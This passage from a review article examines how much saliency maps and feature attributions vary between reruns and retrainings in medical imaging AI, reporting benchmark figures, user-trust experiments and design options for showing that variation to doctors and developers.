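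2. **Sensitivity to the model's weights:** whether the map changes when random numbers replace everything the network has learned. A method passes if the new map resembles the original less than the maps of two different X-rays resemble each other.
3. **"Repeatability":** whether two InceptionV3 networks, trained separately from different random starts, give similar maps, measured by SSIM.
4. **"Reproducibility":** the same comparison between an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121, a network of a different design.

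For comparison, they trained networks only to locate the disease, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. They also tested the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which does not depend on the X-ray being examined.

| Test | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, best method | XRAI, 0.224 | XRAI, 0.519 |
| Utility, worst method | Smoothed Integrated Gradients, 0.024 | Smoothed Integrated Gradients, 0.160 |
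| Utility, average of marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Utility, network trained to locate disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Methods that failed the random-weights test | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| SSIM between two trainings, best method | XRAI, 0.643 | XRAI, 0.836 |
| SSIM between two trainings, worst method | SmoothGrad, 0.176 | SmoothGrad, 0.270 |
| SSIM between two trainings, network trained to locate disease | 0.976 | 0.802 |
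| SSIM between two designs, best method | XRAI, 0.487 | XRAI, 0.754 |
| SSIM between two designs, worst method | Plain gradient, 0.169 | SmoothGrad, 0.184 |

Every method failed at least one criterion. Only XRAI located the disease better than the average of the marked areas on both datasets. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate the disease if the doctor wants to know where it is.

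By metrology's definitions, the "repeatability" row measures retraining variation. A reader who knows the word from PET scans could take 0.176 to mean that SmoothGrad maps of the same network hardly match between runs, which the researchers did not test. SmoothGrad's sampling error is part of the score, but its size is unknown without a second run on one of the networks. Sampling error can't fully explain the low scores, because plain gradients and Integrated Gradients use no random samples and also scored below 0.5 on both datasets.

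Much of the agreement behind XRAI's high scores may come from how it divides up the X-ray, which doesn't depend on what the network has learned. On the pneumothorax images, its maps before and after randomizing the network's weights had an SSIM of 0.814, higher than the 0.643 between two trained networks. The U-Net's 0.976 is probably high partly because mostly black images have a high SSIM.

The utility scores also have a limitation, which Arun and colleagues acknowledge. The scores count any highlighted pixel outside the marked area as an error, but a network may really have used a chest drain outside it, and a map that correctly showed this would lose points. The AUPRC scores measure what the review for radiologists calls plausibility, which is agreement with what a doctor expects, rather than faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model computed.

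### Retrained models in other studies

Maps from retrained networks also disagree when researchers compare whole regions instead of pixels. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, trained networks to recognise glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photos of the back of the eye. They divided the training images into five parts. For each of four network designs, they trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time. In each map, they kept the pixels with at least 75% of the highest value and calculated the share in each of six sectors of the optic disc and in the background.

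The median correlations between networks were generally between 0 and 0.25 for two designs, VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for the other two, ResNet50 and Xception. A correlation of 0.25 is very low, since Sigut and colleagues found correlations of up to about that size between trained networks and networks with random weights.

These figures include more than the effect of random starts. Any two networks shared only three quarters of their training images, and three of the seven methods in this comparison (SmoothGrad and two variants) add random noise. The 75% cutoff could also make the sector shares unstable, because one unusually bright pixel raises the cutoff for the whole map. Sigut and colleagues warn against blaming the saliency methods for the disagreement, since equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the eye.

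In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed repeatedly trained a DenseNet-121 network to detect edema on chest X-rays, using a set of 77,483 images, and explained each version with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two versions an explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the separability of the two versions is 2 × |M − 0.5|, and consistency is 1 minus the average separability. Consistency is therefore 1 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 0 if it always identifies the right version.

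Consistency was about 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients, so the classifier recognised the right version about 83% and 92% of the time, respectively. Combining three networks into one model raised SHAP's consistency only to 0.34. On handwritten digits, SHAP had a consistency of 0.94 for support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training has little randomness, but at most 0.07 for single neural networks. Watson and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from how neural networks learn, not from the explanation methods.

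Their measure detects even small systematic differences between versions, so a low consistency score doesn't mean a doctor would see a difference between the maps. It is also largely insensitive to rerun variation. If two maps were pure random noise from the same distribution, no classifier could reliably tell which network produced which map, and consistency would be close to 1. A maker of a SmoothGrad device could therefore get a good score by using very few samples.

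In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much of a map stays the same after retraining on ordinary photos. They trained 30 networks of the same design from different random starts, averaged their maps for each photo, and divided the size of this average by the size of the spread around it. When this signal-to-noise ratio is below 1, the maps' differences are larger than what they have in common.

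The expected cosine similarity between the maps of two such networks is roughly R²/(1 + R²), because only the common part contributes to their agreement. The table gives the range over three network designs and two sets of photos.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate similarity of two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.42 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44–0.59 | 0.16–0.26 |
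| SmoothGrad | 0.47–0.88 | 0.18–0.44 |
| LIME | 0.61–1.00 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 0.82–3.17 | 0.40–0.91 |

Only Grad-CAM scored above 1, but its maps are coarse, and Woerl and colleagues still found cases where two networks' Grad-CAM maps could lead to different interpretations. They treat every saliency method as deterministic, so for SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad, the noise they attribute to training also includes sampling error.

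Their remedy is to average the maps of many retrained networks, which reduces both kinds of noise. Averaging 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5 times, so SmoothGrad's lowest value would rise from 0.47 to about 2.6, and two such averages would have a similarity of about 0.87. The average shows which parts of an image tend to influence networks of this kind, but it doesn't explain the prediction of the one network a hospital uses.

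Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate the causes of retraining variation more carefully in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks for each setting and varied only the starting weights, only the order of the training examples, or only the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Their four attribution methods use no random sampling, so the maps contained no sampling error. They compared only networks of similar accuracy that predicted the same class.

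In Apicella and colleagues' study, different starting weights generally reduced the top-k overlap most on tabular data. On images, the three causes differed less in their effect. The reason is unclear because the study used a different network design for each type of data. Watson and colleagues had found similar consistency whichever training setting they changed. Neither the photos nor the tables in Apicella and colleagues' study were medical, so a device maker can't assume that the same ranking of causes holds for X-rays.

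### What a device maker would have to report

A manufacturer would first have to say what its heatmap is for, because the purpose determines which differences matter. If a radiologist uses the map to decide which lung to look at again, the manufacturer should report how often the highlighted lung changes between runs. If she uses it to find a nodule, the manufacturer should report how far the brightest spot moves.

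Suppose the spot's position varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 mm in each direction. The repeatability coefficient is 1.96 × √2 × 4, or about 11 mm. This is precise enough to tell the left lung from the right but not to locate a nodule 8 mm across. Taking four times as many samples would halve the coefficient to roughly 5.5 mm if the movement shrinks in proportion to the sampling error. The movement could be less regular, for instance if the spot jumps between two equally bright regions, so the maker should also report the worst cases.

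Measuring this spread is much easier for software than for a PET scanner, because rerunning software requires no second scan or further radiation exposure. With two runs on each of 35 images, the upper end of a 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 30% above the estimate, compared with about 7% for 500 images. *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation* cites a US National Academies recommendation that researchers report the relevant uncertainties of their results, and includes those caused by chance.

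The maker would also need to test near-duplicate images to learn how stable the map is in practice and to apply the laboratories' rule of thumb. If the spot moves by 8 mm between near-duplicates for reasons other than sampling, a sampling error of 4 mm raises the total to √(8² + 4²), or 8.9 mm. Outsiders can run tests of this general kind on commercial software. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* describes one, which applied subtle changes to chest X-rays and brain scans and included a vendor's research prototype.

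The maker should report a separate number for how much the heatmaps vary with retraining. When it replaces the network with a retrained version, the heatmaps may change even if accuracy stays the same, and a hospital that has learned to read the old maps should know by how much. If the maker claims that the maps show where a disease is visible in general, it should average the maps of several networks. Apicella and colleagues advise reporting such an average with its standard deviation, or with how often each feature is among the top k, so that the average doesn't hide disagreement between the networks.

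These figures would not show that the map is faithful to the model. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a 2026 paper on brain-scan software, says that a heatmap's visual similarity to a lesion is not an evaluation. For 47 patients, it reports how much of the attribution falls inside the lesion, how removing or adding the highlighted pixels changes the output, and whether randomizing the network's weights degrades the map. None of these tests compares two runs, so a stochastic method would also need repeatability figures.

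*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists not to settle a disagreement between two explanation methods by choosing the one that matches their clinical intuition, because this only confirms what they already believe. The same applies to two runs of one method. A device with a button that redraws the heatmap would encourage this mistake, unless it kept the earlier maps on screen or combined all the runs and marked the regions where they disagree.

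## How users respond when explanations change

Many technical papers assert that unstable explanations damage trust, but few test this. Zhang and colleagues, who ran LIME repeatedly on the same inputs, wrote in 2019 that uncertainty in an explanation casts doubt on the prediction and even on the model, but they did not ask users for their reactions. *BayLIME* (2020), which proposes a Bayesian version of LIME, measures consistency with Kendall's W, a statistic for agreement among raters, using repeated explanations as the raters rather than people. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) states that, ideally, LIME's explanations should differ imperceptibly whatever the random sample. What is perceptible depends on the viewer, but Bansal, Hwang and their colleagues later measured the differences with formulas.

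A limited search found no experiment on how people react to two runs of the same saliency map. The closest evidence comes from three experiments in which other material changed. The material was feature scores in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues), and text written by chatbots in *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025).

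| Experiment | People | What changed | Main difference from a heatmap rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 | The feature scores, after small changes to the input | The input changed, and the researchers made up the changes in the scores |
| Lee and colleagues | 252 | The answer, between passages on the same question | Readers saw text about a fact, not an explanation of a model |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | Statements within one explanation that contradicted each other | Readers saw a single output, also in text |

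Wang and colleagues' experiment showed people the material most similar to saliency maps, but Lee and colleagues' experiment is closer to the situation of a map changing between runs, because the same question produced different outputs.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is a decision to act on its advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots, takes this distinction from earlier research and adds that appropriate reliance depends on whether the advice is accurate. A user relies on a system appropriately if she follows its correct advice and overrules its incorrect advice. A drop in trust is therefore an improvement if she trusted the system too much, and a loss if her trust was justified.

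Trust and reliance can also change by very different amounts. In *Why not both?* (2023), people made predictions with a model's help and rated their trust in it and their reliance on it. When they switched from their own answer to the model's, their reliance scores rose by 33% but their trust scores by only 5.5%. People can agree with a model without relying on it much. In 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, people rated their reliance below 3 out of 7, which suggests that they mostly followed their own judgement.

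### The University of Technology Sydney study

Wang and colleagues recruited 30 people through their own social networks, most of them aged 25 to 34 and all with a university education. A model predicted secondary-school students' performance, from A+ to F, using ten features such as study time, absences and past failures. Each participant completed 16 tasks. In each task, they saw one student's data and performance level, usually with an explanation, and then predicted the level of a new student.

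Twelve of the tasks tested fidelity, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model. The researchers adjusted LIME and SHAP explanations by hand to match a separate measure of each feature's importance (high fidelity) or to differ strongly from it (low fidelity). In a third condition, participants saw no explanation.

The other four tasks tested robustness. Participants saw a student's data change slightly twice, with an updated LIME explanation each time. In the high-robustness version, the feature scores changed only a little, while in the low-robustness version they fluctuated a lot. The researchers simulated these fluctuations rather than producing them through LIME's random sampling.

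After each task, participants rated five statements, such as "I trust the results from the ML explanation system", from 1 to 5. The study also used a "behaviour-based" measure of trust, the share of a participant's decisions that were appropriate.

| Comparison | Self-reported trust | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| High or low fidelity against no explanation | No significant difference | More with an explanation |
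| High against low fidelity | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| LIME against SHAP at the same fidelity | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| High against low robustness | No significant difference | More with high robustness |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the last row that robustness raises trust when trust is measured by behaviour. The effect was fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations (calculated from the reported t-value of 3.84 for 30 people). But the share of appropriate decisions is a poor measure of trust. People who get fluctuating scores have less usable information, so they may make worse predictions however much they trust the explanation. The result is better evidence that steady explanations are more useful for this task.

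A paired test with 30 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a modest fall in self-reported trust. Each participant also saw each level of robustness only twice.

In the fidelity tasks, participants were supposed to use the true importance of the features as well as the explanation, so a false explanation may have done little harm. The results therefore don't establish that people can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

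These results apply only partly to reruns. When a student's data changes, a participant can reasonably assume the explanation should change too. In a rerun, the data stays the same, so people might react more strongly to a changed explanation. But a change that is obvious in a list of ten scores can be hard to see in a heatmap.

### Contradictory answers from chatbots

Lee and colleagues asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave a first answer and then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. The researchers had written the passages in advance with ChatGPT's help, so they could control how many passages were right and whether the passages agreed. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's capacity.

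People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower. One said you can't trust it to give a real answer, though others thought its reasoning still seemed sound. Average comprehension was about the same whether or not the passages conflicted. Conflict appeared to improve comprehension only in a regression that adjusted for other factors, such as the share of correct passages. In separate analyses, this held for readers of two passages but not of three. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider" the information.

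The study also recorded how many people switched from their first answer to the AI's. When three passages conflicted, the AI's answer was the one that appeared twice. The table combines the published counts.

| First answer | AI's answer | Switched when passages agreed (or there was only one) | Switched when three passages conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
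| Right | Wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflict reduced switching to the right answer about as much as switching to the wrong one, which looks more like general caution than better judgement. The groups were small, though, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two effects. Lee and colleagues interpret the lower switching rates as a sign that conflict encourages people to examine the text critically.

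Whether general caution helps depends on how often the AI is right. If a reader and the AI disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them and the reader in the other 20, the switching rates in the table would lead to about 77 correct final answers when the passages agree and 63 when they conflict. If the AI is right in only 20 cases and the reader in the other 80, the totals would be about 23 and 39. Conflict between passages is most useful as a warning if it occurs mainly when the AI is wrong.

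Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and saw that participants treated contradictions as a sign of unreliability. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from prepared chatbot responses. Adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. However, they relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself than if the explanation was consistent or missing.

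Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected reliance. The comparison also covers only wrong answers, so it can't show whether contradictions would make people rely less on right answers too, as the switching counts from Lee and colleagues suggest.

The text experiments are probably a better guide to how users respond to stark changes in a heatmap, such as a highlighted region that moves from one lung to the other, than to changes in a pattern of fine dots. Readers can easily see that two passages naming different countries can't both be right, but two heatmaps of the same X-ray rarely contradict each other so plainly, and viewers may not know how much difference is normal. Viewers also start with no answer of their own about which pixels the network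 used.

### What data scientists do when explanations conflict

People who build models regularly see conflicting explanations, though usually from different methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

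The interviewees described what they count as disagreement:

| Difference between two explanations | Interviewees who count it |
|---|---|
| Different top features | 21 of 25 |
| Top features that raise the score in one and lower it in the other | 19 of 25 |
| A different order among the top features | 18 of 25 |
| A different order between particular features of interest | 16 of 25 |

Rerunning SHAP or LIME can cause all of these differences. By the interviewees' criteria, the two SHAP runs in the earlier five-feature loan example disagree, although their scores were close. Nearly all interviewees (24) said they can't compare scores between methods, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. That objection doesn't apply to two runs of the same method with the same background data. A data scientist who reruns SHAP can look at how much the scores changed as well as the order of the features,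 and may find that two features swapped places because they were almost tied.

Disagreement between explanations can also affect trust in the model itself. One interviewee described a rejected loan application in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another. The interviewee would trust the prediction if given the first explanation but not the second, although the prediction was the same.

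In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. If they saw any disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in 7.0% of those that involved that method. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

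Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 participants.

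These categories do not include rerunning the methods. Three of the six methods in the online study (LIME, Kernel SHAP and SmoothGrad) normally use random samples, so part of a disagreement between two of them could be sampling error. Rerunning each method a few times would show how much. The answers also suggest that people comparing two runs of one method may rely more on intuition, since they could not prefer one run for its theory.

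### What clinicians ask of a heatmap

Studies with clinicians have compared explanation methods rather than repeated runs, but they show what doctors look for in a map. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues surveyed 54 medical professionals from eight countries. Participants saw ten images of the bowel, each with a Grad-CAM map, a SHAP map and a model's prediction of whether the image contained a polyp (a growth that can become cancerous). Two predictions were wrong.

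Thirty respondents said Grad-CAM would be useful in practice, three chose SHAP, and 14 wanted both. Many found SHAP's map confusing. One respondent praised Grad-CAM because "the red part is mostly in the same spot as the lesion", while another doubted that the program could identify polyps because the red area did not cover them. Hicks and colleagues point out that the map is meant to show why the model made its prediction, not to find the polyp.

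Pathologists seem to have similar expectations. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues write in *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) that a pathologist expects the highlighted features to resemble the structure she is looking for. They asked one experienced pathologist to assess maps from two methods on 87 slides of prostate tissue. He judged that both picked out the patterns that indicate cancer, but that one produced many more false positives. In the pilot study *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (2025), Manz, Bäcker and colleagues had 15 pathologists at one German hospital rate five heatmap methods for grading prostate cancer. Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad regions, did best, and most participants found the explanations helpful. None of the five methods has a random step in its usual form, so the study doesn't show how the pathologists would have reacted to changing maps.

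If doctors judge a saliency map by whether it covers the lesion, they may misinterpret changes between runs. Suppose the bright area covers a polyp in one run and lies beside it in the next. A doctor could take the first map as confirmation and the second as a fault in the model, even though the model and its prediction have not changed. She may also miss large changes elsewhere in the map if the polyp stays bright.

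### What a fixed seed does to trust

A fixed seed will probably make users trust an explanation more than they would if they saw it change, although the search found no direct test of this either. Fixing the seed doesn't reduce the sampling error, so the additional trust has no basis.

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, some participants read three passages that all named Germany. The second and third were paraphrases of the first, so they added no evidence. Even so, eight of the nine participants in this group who had first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. Rerunning a heatmap three times with the same seed is roughly similar. The heatmaps agree but add no evidence, and the user may think she has checked the result.

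Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be clear and convincing but unfaithful to the model, and so give users unjustified confidence. Fixing the random seed adds to this risk by making the explanation seem more dependable. If reruns agree because the user drew more samples, greater trust is somewhat justified, at least with regard to random sampling.

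### For and against showing the spread

Software can show the spread between runs as intervals, as the share of runs that highlight a region, or as several maps side by side. Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability and uncertainty*, argue for displaying the uncertainty of explanations in healthcare. They say that many users see explanations as objective and precise, and that an explanation without a measure of uncertainty can make users overconfident. Their position paper does not test this idea on users. In the German Credit refusal, for example, an applicant who saw only one of the five lists might spend a year improving a feature that the next run would have left out.

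A developer who sees from the spread that two features are nearly tied can draw more samples or report a tie. Kim and colleagues consider highlighting inconsistencies a promising way to reduce reliance on wrong answers, but they advise testing any such display with users first.

One objection to showing uncertainty is that users may not understand it. Salvi and colleagues concede that clinicians can find measures of uncertainty hard to interpret. In the chatbot studies that Kim and colleagues review, some ways of expressing uncertainty improved reliance and others did not.

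A more serious problem is that users may understand the display but draw the wrong conclusion from it. The spread between runs measures how much the explanation varies, but users may take it as a sign that the prediction is doubtful. It is not a reliable sign because, as Hwang and colleagues found, confident predictions can also have unstable explanations. If the spread is only weakly related to whether a prediction is right, showing it may make users rely less on right and wrong predictions alike, as conflict between passages apparently did.

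Lee and colleagues also simulated AI systems that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every accuracy level, people who saw two or three passages had a lower opinion of the AI than people who saw one. A hospital that displays several heatmaps could therefore make doctors doubt a model that is nearly always right.

A narrow spread can mislead users into trusting an explanation too much. For SHAP with a K-Means background, displaying the spread would suggest precision without showing how far the scores were from the full-data explanation. The display might also raise trust simply by looking scientific. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites a similar effect in chatbots, where citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

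One doctor in the polyp survey said there isn't enough time to check an explanation during a colonoscopy. Several maps would take longer to read than one, and longer to compute. Krebs and colleagues replaced occlusion, which needed about 27 minutes per slide, partly because slow explanations can discourage pathologists from using a system. Occlusion has no random step, but a sampling method that needed several runs per slide would have the same problem.

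Showing the spread makes the most sense for developers and auditors, who have time to study it and can rerun the method. For doctors and loan applicants, it is probably better to reduce the sampling error first and then show only the differences that could affect a decision. A heatmap could mark the regions that stay bright in nearly all runs, with a note that the marking describes the explanation and not the diagnosis. A refusal letter could list the reasons that appear in nearly all runs and leave out the scores. Both designs need testing with correct and incorrect predictions, because a display that lowers trust equally in both does not help people decide when to rely on the model.
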